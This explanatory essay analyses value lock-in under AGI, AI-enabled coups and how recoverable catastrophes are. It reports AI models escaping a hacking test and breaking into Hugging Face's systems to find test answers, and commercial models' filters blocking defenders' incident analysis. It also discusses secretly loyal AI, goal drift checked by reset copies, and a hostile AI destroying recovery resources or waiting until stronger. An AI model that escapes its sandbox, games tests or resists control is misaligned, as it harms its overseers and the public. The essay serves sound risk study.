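Rulers who wanted their policies to outlast them have so far had to rely on their successors to keep them in place. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten tried to end the worship of every god but Aten, and named one of his monuments "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". The old religion gradually returned once he was dead, and people demolished many of the monuments. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would make much more durable arrangements possible.

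The process starts with storing the goal exactly. Later readers have to interpret a written law, but an AGI system that understood the law, or a digital copy of a lawmaker's brain, could judge cases nobody had foreseen. Forethought compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Digital error correction repairs mistakes in stored data, so the system could stay identical for millions or even billions of years.

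Extra copies would protect it against accidents. Suppose ten copies sit at different sites, each site has a 1 percent chance of burning down in any year, and the keepers replace lost copies before the next year. If the fires are independent, the chance of losing all ten in one year is 0.01¹⁰, or 1 in 100 billion billion. A war or a cyberattack could hit every site at once, so copies are a much weaker defense against an enemy.

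The AI systems that run the police or the power grid have to keep learning, and even with perfect storage, what they learn might change their goals. The institution could reload the original system, which has had no chance to drift, and use it to examine the others. It could also test them in simulated emergencies, reset them often to a state known to be safe, and settle difficult questions by a vote among many copies with slightly different experiences.

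These systems also need the power to enforce the goal. In Forethought's version, military and police robots obey a constitution, refer unclear cases to the stored AGI, and stop anyone from building robots that don't obey the constitution. The rulers would no longer depend on soldiers and officials who might refuse orders.

Finnveden and colleagues consider an extreme form of enforcement in which a separate AI system watches each person. In 2022, eight advanced chips cost about $10 an hour to rent and together probably had computing power similar to or greater than a human brain's. At that price, watching 8 billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times what the world economy produced. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, the cost would drop to about $900 per person per year, which a much richer world could afford. A less thorough system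 might be enough, because the institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or escaping to unclaimed parts of space.

What remains is to remove the usual causes of political change.

| Cause of change | Past example | How it might end |
|---|---|---|
| Death | New leaders changed the direction of Soviet and Chinese communism | AI systems don't age, and medicine might stop people from aging |
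| Rebellion | In 1917, Russian soldiers joined the crowds they had orders to disperse | Loyal AI systems replace soldiers and officials |
| Rivals | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a world war after 12 years | One power dominates the world, or conquest becomes too difficult |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism spread | Rulers stop research, or there is nothing important left to invent |

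Removing only one of these causes might achieve little. Finnveden and colleagues cite the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. However, they also cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. A long-lived dictator might still lose power in a coup or a war, so lock-in would require reducing several causes at once.

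### Lock-in escape velocity

The leaders of a world government could start without all of this technology and still reach the "lock-in escape velocity" that Forethought describes, by using each period of secure power to obtain a longer one (10 years, then 20, then 40). The name comes from "longevity escape velocity", the point at which life expectancy rises faster than people age.

Let *h*(*s*) be the regime's risk of falling per year at time *s*. The chance that it is still in power at time *t* is

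S(*t*) = exp(−∫ *h*(*s*) d*s*)

where the integral adds up the risk from the start until *t*. The regime has some chance of lasting forever only if this total stays finite, which roughly means that the yearly risk must fall faster than 1/*t*. Suppose two regimes each face a yearly risk of 10 percent in year 10. Afterward, the first regime's risk falls as 1/*t* and the second's as 10/*t*².

| Year | Chance that the first regime survives | Chance that the second regime survives |
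|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 10% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 37% |

The first regime's risk of falling drops every year, but it is still certain to fall eventually. The second has about a 37 percent chance of never falling.

Even a regime that is certain to fall eventually may last long enough to determine most of the future. Suppose the leaders of a world government have a 10 percent chance of losing power in each period, and each period is twice as long as the one before. If the first period is 10 years, the first 20 add up to more than 10 million years, and the chance of staying in power through all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. This result depends on the doubling, and no government has shown that it can keep doubling how long its power is secure.

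Lock-in could begin without a long-term plan. Finnveden and colleagues point out that AGI might speed up politics and technology so much that people would live through many wars and upheavals in a single lifetime. Leaders who only wanted to survive would then have reason to invest in stability. Once they had inspections, surveillance and reliable AI in place, making their rule last for thousands of years might take little extra investment. They could also decide later which values to lock in, so lock-in might not happen on a single date.

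MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread around their average. If the future is equally likely to be worth 100 units or nothing, the variance is 2,500. It would fall by a third, on average, if events this century had a one-in-three chance of settling the outcome completely and otherwise left the odds unchanged. The same would be true if they were certain to shift the odds from 50–50 to about 79–21, in one direction or the other. The estimate is a personal judgment, and it covers good outcomes as well as bad ones, so a regulator could not treat it as an expected loss of a third of the future's value.

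### Values, institutions and the people in power

A society can lock in its institutions without locking in its values. An AI-enforced constitution might guarantee elections every four years forever, while voters became kinder or crueler over the centuries. Values could also be locked in while institutions change. If parents could choose their children's beliefs, a single religion might outlast hundreds of governments. MacAskill considers the persistence of values much more important than the survival of any particular regime.

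Values and institutions also help preserve each other, because institutions reward some kinds of behavior and the values people develop help keep the institutions in place. *Position* (2026), a paper about which values AI should follow, describes this as a joint equilibrium. Some differences in values can be traced to institutions that disappeared long ago, so abolishing a bad institution might not immediately change the values it encouraged. The paper argues that AI systems designed to follow people's existing preferences would strengthen these combinations of values and institutions, including the worst ones.

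The most direct route to lock-in is for a few people to seize power. Coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025; summarized by Forethought) describes how AI could remove this need. AI systems might be loyal to a leader rather than an institution, so a president's robot army would obey an illegal order. Someone, such as a company executive, could also train secret loyalties into systems that the government later buys. Or a small group might have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design. Possible safeguards include AI systems that refuse to help with coups, several suppliers for military AI, and limits on what even senior executives can access.

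A successful coup could lead to lock-in because the dictator may never give up power or reconsider. MacAskill thinks either change is less likely than it might seem, because a dictator has obvious reasons to stay in charge and never has to listen to opposing arguments. People who seize power are also more likely than average to be sadistic or narcissistic, so the values they lock in could be unusually bad.

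If a regime could design the preferences of new AI systems, and perhaps of children, most of the population might sincerely support it. It would then have little need for secret police. An observer could not tell from the citizens' approval whether they had chosen their values freely.

### Lock-in without a ruler

Lock-in could happen even if nobody ruled the world. Suppose many groups settle different star systems, and settled systems are nearly impossible to conquer. The original division of territory could then last indefinitely, whether it came from a race, an auction or a treaty. A company that claimed 30 percent of the reachable stars because it had the best rockets for a decade might still own them a million years later.

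MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that star systems would be this easy to defend, though he isn't confident. Attackers would have to travel many light-years in view of the defenders, and they would know only where their targets had been years earlier. Defenders could surround the system with dust, which would cause powerful explosions when it hit a ship traveling close to the speed of light. They could also threaten to destroy everything worth capturing. The race might start soon after AI began to speed up technological progress, because launching small spacecraft toward every star system in the galaxy would probably take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output.

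Permanent ownership would not by itself lock in values because, as MacAskill notes, ideas could still spread between territories that no army could take. Values would become fixed only if the owners' minds did, perhaps because the owners lived forever and had edited their own beliefs. A religious believer could choose to become incapable of doubt. Other people might remove their ability to hold opinions their community condemned, even if no government required it.

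One reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* doubts that a world of immortal institutions with conflicting values would be stable, because they might fight until natural selection decided the outcome. They might never eliminate one another if conquest were difficult, but if it were easy, competition might eventually leave only the values best at winning. The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, distinguishes this convergence from a takeover by a single power. Convergence could be just as permanent as a takeover, but nobody would have chosen the result.

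Neglect could also lock in values. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) discusses what would have happened if people had trained influential AI systems in the 1960s. The systems would have absorbed moral errors that many people did not recognize at the time. If their designers had given them no way to update, they might have kept applying the same values long after society would otherwise have changed.

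Binding commitments could have a similar effect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI could let a country irrevocably commit to retaliating against an attack with weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliation would also harm that country. Several countries might make such commitments to protect themselves and together create a danger that none of them could remove.

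### Whether a lock-in would last

The most obvious reason to doubt that lock-in could happen is that societies have always changed. Forethought replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. The analogy shows that past change does not rule out future stability, but it does not show that society resembles a roulette wheel. The better reply is that past regimes fell for identifiable reasons, such as rebellion and foreign rivals, that advanced AI might remove.

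Finnveden and colleagues add a statistical argument. If there is a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, society will eventually enter one. At 0.1 percent per year, the chance is about 63 percent within 1,000 years and more than 99 percent within 5,000. The argument assumes that such states exist and that people can't make entering one less likely over time. It also doesn't show which feature of society would become stable.

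Hanson objects that immortality doesn't produce stable values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age, but it still changes and decays. These examples show that survival isn't enough to keep values stable, but they don't show that an AI-enforced institution would drift, because none of them includes a perfect copy of the original that could inspect and correct its successors.

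Finnveden and colleagues are least certain about goal drift. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift. Voting among copies would help only if the copies drifted for different reasons. If each of 15 copies has an independent 10 percent chance of going wrong, the chance that most of them will go wrong is about 1 in 30,000. But if the same new argument persuades all 15, voting offers no protection.

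An institution could prevent this by forbidding its AI systems to consider certain arguments, or by halting philosophy and technology. Such a society would be stable but might not develop the means to leave Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable. Finnveden and colleagues are therefore most confident about stability lasting millions of years on Earth. Setting aside possible encounters with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

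All of this requires people to give AI systems reliable goals, which nobody yet knows how to do. The task would be easier for an institution that already dominated the world, because it could use slow, expensive methods without worrying about competitors. It could also settle for AI of roughly human ability. If people never learned to control even these systems, the likely result would be rule by misaligned AI rather than a return to ordinary politics.

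Finnveden and colleagues' main claim also assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up an institution. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, considers such an agreement utopian. But lock-in might not require one, because a country with a large lead in AI might dominate the others, or first lock in its own institutions and expand later. Schliesser also notes that most of the lasting examples in MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* came from conquest.

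Schliesser is more persuasive in arguing that MacAskill gives technology too much weight and institutions too little. Writing preserved old ideas for thousands of years, but it also let people express many new ones. AI could likewise increase the variety of values if political institutions protected disagreement. Lock-in may therefore be technically feasible, but its probability depends heavily on who controls the technology and what limits they face.

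Hanson adds that even a regime that ruled the whole Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. This is a good objection to the claim that such a regime could last forever, but it makes little difference to anyone living under it. Finnveden and colleagues count a global value lock-in as important if it lasts for at least millions of years and substantially affects the value of the future.

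### When a lock-in is a catastrophe

Some things might be worth locking in. A permanent ban on slavery would protect people against a later government that wanted to bring it back, and most people would not regret losing that option. MacAskill, quoted by Hanson, describes a "lock-in paradox", in which society must lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson warns that a central power strong enough to prevent harmful competition might itself cause the lock-in it was meant to prevent.

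Even the ban on slavery could prove too narrow if it were locked in. Suppose an AI-enforced constitution protects "every human being" and nobody can amend it. If people later created digital minds that could suffer, the ban would not cover them, and the constitution might prevent anyone from extending it. MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital, so an omission that seemed minor when people wrote the law could eventually affect nearly everyone.

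A better ban would keep its protections but let people extend them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest institutions that resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. For example, a government could be impossible to overthrow by force but still have to accept election results. This works only if voters can think independently and the AI systems enforce even unwelcome results.

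A lock-in is an existential catastrophe only if it also passes Greaves's test of lost expected value. Suppose the future has an expected value of 60 units while it is open, and extinction has a value of zero. The values in the table are invented, and each accounts for the chance that people will later correct the problem.

| What becomes locked in | Expected value afterward | Loss | Existential catastrophe? |
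|---|---|---|---|
| A worldwide calendar | 60 | 0% | No |
| A ban on slavery that people can extend | 63 | None (a gain) | No |
| A comfortable society that stops exploring | 40 | 33% | No |
| Laws that ignore the suffering of digital minds | 15 | 75% | Yes at α = 0.5, no at α = 0.9 |
| A cruel dictatorship | 2 | 97% | Yes at both thresholds |

The comfortable society's permanent loss of 20 units would still matter to a risk budget based on lost expected value.

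Such values are hard to assign because a future could seem wonderful and still be far worse than the best one available. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in the same Forethought series by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, proposes a way to compare futures. A near-best future is more than twice as good as a comfortable one if a coin toss between the near-best future and near-term extinction is better than getting the comfortable one for certain. Many people would refuse that gamble, either because they value the two futures differently or because they object to risking everyone's lives. The comparison makes clear what "twice as good" means, but it doesn't settle the ethical disagreement.

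Whether a lock-in is a catastrophe also depends on what would have happened otherwise, so people who agree about what the locked-in society would be like can disagree about whether it is a catastrophe. MacAskill thinks humanity's chance of surviving this century is above 80 percent, but expects the future after that to be less than 10 percent as good as the best feasible one. If the best future is worth 100 units and those figures are exactly 80 and 10 percent, the expected value is 8 units. A lock-in that fixed the future at 8 units would then cause no loss under Greaves's test, even though it ruled out a future more than 12 times better. For someone who had expected 60 units, the same lock-in would destroy about 87 percent of the future's expected value.

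## Whether the event or the surviving civilization decides recoverability

An assessor needs to know in advance which catastrophes will lead to one of the four permanent outcomes. The two pandemics in the example may have ended differently because of the pathogens or because of the societies they struck. According to the *event account*, recoverability depends on the kind of catastrophe. According to the *capacity account*, it depends on the people, knowledge, resources, institutions and freedom of action that the survivors have left.

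### Sorting events by kind

Some events seem irreversible by nature. If a gamma-ray burst killed everyone on Earth, it would make no difference how much food people had stored or how well their governments worked.

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) classifies extinction risks partly by how they would reach the last survivors. A *ubiquity risk*, such as a deadly toxin spread through the whole atmosphere, is present everywhere people could live. A *vector risk*, such as a pandemic, goes wherever people carry it. An *agency risk* comes from a person or an AI system that tries to reach everyone. Other events would leave survivors but ruin their environment (a *habitat risk*) or permanently remove an ability that society needs in the long run (a *capability risk*).

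The main advantage of the event account is that people can sort events in this way before they happen. An isolated community that grows its own food has a good chance of surviving a vector risk but no chance of surviving a ubiquity risk, and we can see this without forecasting the politics of 2050. A regulator could publish a list of irreversible events, so developers would know in advance which ones to avoid. The newsletter post *What could go wrong?* describes a 2023 UN report that does something similar for disasters in general. The report used a survey of experts about 302 hazards to identify ten with particular potential to grow into global or existential catastrophes.

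*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) quotes Ord as understanding an existential catastrophe to be "a single decisive event". This does not necessarily support the event account, since an event can be decisive because of when and where it happens. The shot that started the First World War, for example, might have had little effect in a calmer Europe.

### The same shock in different societies

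According to the UN report, its ten hazards can become global catastrophes only in combination with vulnerabilities and exposures. In a flood, the hazard is the water, the exposure is the number of people living on the flood plain, and the vulnerability is that their houses are weak and they have nowhere to go. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018) complain that researchers often describe existential risks in terms of single origin events. They argue that preventing hazards is too narrow an aim, because weaknesses in human systems can also turn a disaster into an existential one.

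Suppose the same pandemic kills half the engineers in each of two societies, and each needs 100,000 engineers to rebuild. The first society had 2 million and has 1 million left, so it can start rebuilding immediately. The second had only 20,000, because it had stopped training people for jobs that machines did better, and it has 10,000 left. It must first train 90,000 more, and its machines and books may decay before it finishes.

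An earlier disaster can create this kind of weakness. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had forced planes to divert there, and the airport was too congested for them to use separate routes for taxiing and takeoff. Neither the attack nor the diversions would have killed those passengers if the airport had been less crowded. They point out that two global catastrophes in quick succession might likewise cause extinction when neither would have alone.

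The capacity account has its own difficulty, because no single measure of a society's capacity applies to every disaster. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which places would best withstand global catastrophes, found none resilient to all of them. Australia did well in the widest range of scenarios, but even it would need continued trade and international cooperation. The study lists geographic isolation, self-sufficiency, good government and decentralization as the most common sources of resilience, and notes that many of them conflict. For example, a remote island may keep out a pandemic but then run short of medicine and spare parts.

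The most defensible view is that recoverability depends on both the event and the society that survives it. How much each matters varies, as these invented figures illustrate.

| Event | Recoverability in a prepared society | Recoverability in a weakened society |
|---|---|---|
| Power grids fail worldwide for a month | 99.9% | 95% |
| A pandemic kills a billion people | 98% | 60% |
| A hostile AI system takes control | 5% | 1% |
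| A gamma-ray burst kills everyone | 0% | 0% |

The view that the event decides recoverability works well for the gamma-ray burst and fairly well for the takeover. For the pandemic, the chance of a permanent outcome rises from 2 to 40 percent if the civilization is weak, so classing pandemics as "recoverable" would hide that difference.

### Splitting the risk into parts

Sienicki and Sienicki express the capacity account as a formula. Let *C* be a civilization-scale catastrophe caused by AI, and let *E* be the event that at least one permanent outcome occurs. Let *Q* be recoverability after *C*. Then

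P(*E*) = P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + P(*E* without *C*)

The first term is the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the chance of not recovering from it. The second covers permanent outcomes that people reach without any such catastrophe, as they might in gradual disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki leave lock-in out of *E*, but one could add any lock-in that destroys most of the future's value.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 2 percent, recoverability is 90 percent, and the chance of a permanent outcome without a catastrophe is 0.3 percent. The total chance of a permanent outcome is then 0.02 × 0.1 + 0.003, or 0.5 percent. Better food stores and backup power might raise recoverability to 95 percent, which would lower the total only to 0.4 percent. Even perfect recovery from catastrophes would leave 0.3 percent, because these supplies don't help people who are losing their influence when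 nothing is in short supply.

The formula follows from the rules of probability, so it can't be used to work out what the numbers are. It also doesn't show that the catastrophe caused the permanent outcome, since the two could occur together by coincidence. *Q* depends on what counts as a catastrophe. If an assessor lowers the threshold to include smaller disasters, recoverability will probably look better, but the total risk will be the same.

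Estimating *Q* separately for each permanent outcome also leaves overall recoverability uncertain, because the estimates don't show how often the outcomes occur together. Suppose that after a catastrophe there is a 10 percent chance of collapse without recovery and a 10 percent chance of permanent disempowerment. Recoverability is 90 percent if the two always occur together and 80 percent if they never do. Multiplying 0.9 by 0.9 gives 81 percent, which is correct only if the outcomes are independent. They probably aren't, because a society that cannot rebuild is also in a poor position to resist control.

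### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues divide the chance of catastrophe further, which helps to show where extra protection would do the most good. They describe three layers of defense. *Prevention* stops a catastrophe from starting, *response* stops it from becoming global, and *resilience* stops a global catastrophe from causing extinction. If the three layers fail with probabilities *c*, *g* and *e*, the probability of extinction is

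*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Each probability assumes that the earlier layers have failed. The product *c* × *g* corresponds to the chance of catastrophe in Sienicki and Sienicki's formula, and *e* corresponds to 1 − *Q* if extinction is the only permanent outcome considered.

Suppose that *c* is 20 percent, *g* is 10 percent and *e* is 5 percent, so *p* is 0.1 percent. Halving *c* to 10 percent halves *p*, and so does halving *e* to 2.5 percent. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which probability people could halve the most times for the same money. A probability near 100 percent is usually hard to halve. Once a large asteroid has hit the Earth, for instance, almost nothing could keep the disaster local, so it makes sense to spend on deflecting asteroids and securing food instead. In most cases each layer has some cheap improvements, and a large enough budget should pay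 for improvements to all three.

The layers may share a weakness. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well or badly governed, and that each layer fails 10 percent of the time under good government and 50 percent under bad. The extinction risk is then the average of 0.1³ and 0.5³, or 6.3 percent. Multiplying the layers' average failure rates of 30 percent would give only 2.7 percent. A disaster that has already passed two layers has probably struck a badly governed world, so resilience fails in about 48 percent of such cases. An assessor who used the 30 percent average would therefore be too optimistic about recovery.

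Good government would strengthen every layer. ÓhÉigeartaigh makes a related argument for working on disasters that probably couldn't kill everyone, because a civilization that handles them well will have more resources, foresight and ability to coordinate when a worse threat arrives.

### Why better safety can lower recoverability

The share of catastrophes that would be recoverable is a poor measure of progress, because it can fall even as the risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe falls. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe, and one in ten catastrophes would be unrecoverable. A new safeguard prevents most of the recoverable catastrophes but only half of the unrecoverable ones. The chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe drops from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, but a larger share of the remaining catastrophes would be unrecoverable.

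| | Before the safeguard | After the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a recoverable catastrophe | 9% | 1% |
| Chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe | 1% | 0.5% |
| Chance of any catastrophe | 10% | 1.5% |
| Recoverability | 90% | 67% |

The safeguard makes catastrophes much rarer and halves the chance of permanent ruin, yet recoverability falls from 90 to 67 percent. It falls because the safeguard changes which catastrophes still happen, not because survivors are less able to rebuild. This might occur if the safeguard stopped careless users of AI much more reliably than determined ones.

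Recoverability can also rise when the situation has only become worse. If a company created an additional 10 percent chance of recoverable disasters, the chance of any catastrophe would rise from 10 to 20 percent, of which 1 percentage point would still be unrecoverable. Recoverability would therefore rise from 90 to 95 percent. For this reason, Sienicki and Sienicki advise comparing the whole formula before and after an intervention. To find out whether society itself has become better at recovering, an assessor would have to keep the list of catastrophes fixed.

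### If civilization can collapse more than once

A society that rebuilds will face the same kinds of danger again. A simple model treats each civilization as an attempt to reach lasting safety. Suppose that every attempt has a 60 percent chance of success, a 30 percent chance of collapse and a 10 percent chance of extinction, and that a collapsed society has a probability *r* of eventually making another attempt. If *V* is the chance of eventual success at the start of an attempt, then

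*V* = 0.6 + 0.3 × *r* × *V*, so *V* = 0.6 / (1 − 0.3*r*)

If only lasting safety has value, extinction destroys all of *V*. A collapse leaves an expected value of *r* × *V*, so the expected loss is (1 − *r*) × *V*, which is 1 − *r* of the loss from extinction.

| Chance of another attempt (*r*) | Chance of eventual success | Cost of a collapse, compared with extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 10% |
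| 67% | 75% | 33% |
| 50% | 71% | 50% |
| 10% | 62% | 90% |

These figures affect which disasters deserve the most attention. In each attempt, collapse is three times as likely as extinction. When *r* is 90 percent, the expected loss from a collapse is only a tenth of the loss from extinction, so extinction accounts for most of the total expected loss. The two contribute equally when *r* is two-thirds, and collapse contributes more when *r* is lower. Parfit's view that killing everyone is far worse than killing 99 percent therefore depends on a high *r*. The evidence on rebuilding gives some reason to expect a high value but doesn't establish one.

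The model assumes that each attempt is as promising as the last, which is optimistic if every civilization uses up easily reached fuel and ore. Suppose that later attempts have a 30 percent chance of success, a 50 percent chance of collapse and a 20 percent chance of extinction. With *r* still at 90 percent, the chance of eventual success is about 75 percent before any collapse and 49 percent after the first one. The first collapse therefore reduces the chance of eventual success by about a third as much as extinction would, even though the survivors will very probably try again. If the survivors learned to be more careful with dangerous technology, that fraction could instead be less than a tenth.

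How people should prepare depends on why later attempts might fail. If the main danger is that a natural disaster will strike before the survivors have rebuilt, they need to recover quickly. If resources will run out after two or three attempts, leaving coal and scrap metal for them may be more useful than helping them rebuild a century sooner.

Even a setback that nobody would call a catastrophe can reduce the future's expected value. If a severe recession delays lasting safety by 10 years, and the chance of collapse is 0.2 percent in each of those years, the delay adds about a 2 percent chance of collapse. If collapse is a third as bad as extinction, the recession reduces the future's expected value by about 0.7 percent.

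### Damage that builds up

Kasirzadeh distinguishes *decisive* existential risk, in which powerful AI causes an abrupt catastrophe, from *accumulative* existential risk, in which a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate almost impossible, hackers exploit household devices, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. People have lived with these problems for years. Then a cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people who no longer trust official information won't cooperate with the emergency response. Countries busy with their own crises cannot help one another, and regional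 conflicts grow into larger wars.

No event in this story is inherently irreversible. Suppose a healthy society would have a 99 percent chance of recovering from the blackout, and each of the ten earlier disruptions lowers that chance by 5 percentage points, leaving it at 49 percent. If the blackout has a 10 percent chance of happening, its contribution to existential risk has risen from 0.1 to 5.1 percent. A regulator working from a list of event types would have recorded ten minor harms and one recoverable blackout, and missed nearly all of that increase.

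One objection is that past civilizations have collapsed without causing extinction or permanent ruin. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. Interconnection explains why a collapse might spread everywhere, but not why the survivors would fail to rebuild over the next thousand years. The scenario is therefore much more convincing as a path to global catastrophe than to permanent collapse.

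Kasirzadeh thinks the complexity of these interacting harms is a reason to monitor them, although critics could also say that nobody can track so many. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that would each watch one sector and share data, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system. Decisive risks would still need central control over the development of advanced AI. But Kasirzadeh doesn't specify how much accumulated damage is too much, and without a threshold the monitors could describe the decline but not say when it had become dangerous.

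### Whether lost capacity is part of the event

A defender of the event account could reply that these examples describe the event too narrowly. A pandemic in a world with few engineers could count as a different kind of event from one in a world with many, and Kasirzadeh's scenario could count as a single catastrophe that lasts for years and ends with a blackout. If events are described this way, the kind of event determines whether people recover.

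This reply is partly right. When a war kills teachers and burns libraries, an assessor should count the lost knowledge as an effect of the war. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' classification includes such losses under capability risk, the loss of an important ability. They admit that they can't clearly distinguish losing an ability in a way that eventually leads to extinction from merely being weakened.

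But the pandemic killed half the engineers in both societies, and one of them already had a shortage. To count that shortage as part of the event, an assessor would need to know the state of the society when the pandemic struck. The event account would then lose its main advantage, because nobody could sort events without first measuring capacity. If the description of the event includes everything that affects recovery, the claim that the event decides recoverability becomes true by definition.

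Treating the whole history as a single event also makes it harder to decide how much of the harm to count against each company's risk budget. For example, one company's products may have led a society to stop training engineers, and another company may have released the pathogen 20 years later. It is more useful to record society's condition before the shock, what the shock did to it, and what remained.

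### A break-in that people contained

One incident shows how preparation can affect the result. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that several of its AI models had escaped from a test of their hacking abilities and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. All the evidence suggested that the escaped models were looking for the test answers.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's AI-based monitoring helped it notice the intrusion. It removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It found no sign of tampering with its public models. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity on its own systems when their teams made contact.

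Hugging Face's staff wanted AI models to help analyze thousands of the intruder's actions, but the commercial models they tried first blocked the requests because the safety filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers. They instead ran a freely available model on the company's own computers and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days. Hugging Face now advises others to have such a model ready before an incident. It has also improved its alerts so that a serious warning reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

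The same intrusion might have done much more damage to an organization with no monitoring and no spare tools, as the capacity account predicts. Even so, capacity couldn't repair everything, because a company that can replace a stolen password still cannot erase an intruder's copy of its private data.

The incident is weak evidence about larger disasters. Hugging Face could call on outside specialists and the police, and the rest of the world was working normally. The AI systems were pursuing a narrow goal and apparently weren't trying to prevent recovery. Sienicki and Sienicki note that local incidents can help assess particular recovery methods, but that applying the results to a civilization-scale disaster requires assuming which resources would survive and which systems would fail together.

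### When AI attacks the means of recovery

An AI system that opposed recovery could find out what people were relying on and destroy it first, so shelters and food stores that would save them from an asteroid might not save them from the AI system. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treat agency risks separately because a deliberate attacker can anticipate plans for survival.

Suppose a country has three emergency food stores, any one of which would be enough. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of being unusable after a natural disaster, the chance of losing all three is 0.1 percent. If an AI system attacks all three, with an independent 80 percent chance of destroying each, the chance of losing them all is about 51 percent. If one computer network controls all the stores, a single successful attack is enough, and the chance rises to 80 percent. Separate stores still help against an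 attacker, but far less than their record in natural disasters would suggest.

People can create the same weakness by accident. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that seemingly separate safeguards may depend on the same communications, institutions or AI model, and that recovery plans may rely on the infrastructure they are meant to replace. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of storing the plans for a power cut on computers. A society can also keep its equipment and experts but lose the ability to organize them. If communications fail, repair crews can't coordinate, so the failure lasts longer.

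Gruetzemacher proposes relying on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligent system could not get around, so that people would not have to outsmart it. Food supplies, medicine and backup power are priorities. An AI system can't destroy stored grain by hacking, although it could send a drone to burn it. So physical limits are a good defense against a system that can act only through computers, but a weaker one against a system that controls robots or can persuade people to help it.

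Gruetzemacher also expects resilience to deter an AI system from attempting a takeover, because the system could be less sure of succeeding. If so, better recovery capacity would make a catastrophe less likely as well as less harmful. But deterrence works only on a system that weighs its chances, and such a system might wait until it was stronger. Preparation could also make developers less careful. If it halved the chance of failing to recover but led them to double the risk of catastrophe, the first term in Sienicki and Sienicki's formula would not change.

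A takeover by a hostile AI system is therefore among the cases where the event account comes closest to being right. People could have plenty of food, books and engineers and still be unable to use them. The most important capacities against such a system are those that let people notice the danger and stop it while they are still in control.

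## Recoverability as option value

In the third version of the two pandemics, the survivors kept their farms and engineers but could no longer overrule the institutions in charge, no matter what they later learned. According to the *option account*, a catastrophe is irreversible to the extent that it removes choices that later knowledge would have made valuable.

### Where the idea comes from

In finance, an option is the right, but not the obligation, to do something later. An investor might buy land with gold that costs more to mine than it is worth, because they could mine it if costs fell. Two papers from 1974 applied similar reasoning to the environment.

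*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers authorities deciding whether to preserve a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to logging. If they preserve the forest, they can still log it after discovering that hardly anyone values wilderness, but if they log it, they can't get it back after discovering that people value wilderness highly. As *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) explains, Arrow and Fisher concluded that the authorities should reduce the expected benefit of logging to account for the choices it removes.

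In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) studied plans for a highway around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace each uncertain value with its average will make irreversible decisions too often. This is true even if they don't dislike risk, so option value does not depend on risk aversion.

Fisher later listed three conditions for option value, which Sunstein quotes. The costs and benefits must be uncertain, the uncertainty must be likely to shrink over time, and at least one choice must be irreversible.

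### A handover to an AI system

Suppose a government is deciding whether to give an AI system authority over the economy. There is an 80 percent chance that the system is trustworthy. The handover is worth 100 units if it is and −200 if it isn't, while keeping authority in human hands is worth zero. If nobody can undo the handover, acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40. This is more than zero, so a government that considered only these two choices would go ahead.

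But suppose a year of tests would reveal for certain whether the system is trustworthy and reduce the payoff by 10 units. The government would then hand over authority only to a trustworthy system, so the expected value of waiting is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 − 10 = 70.

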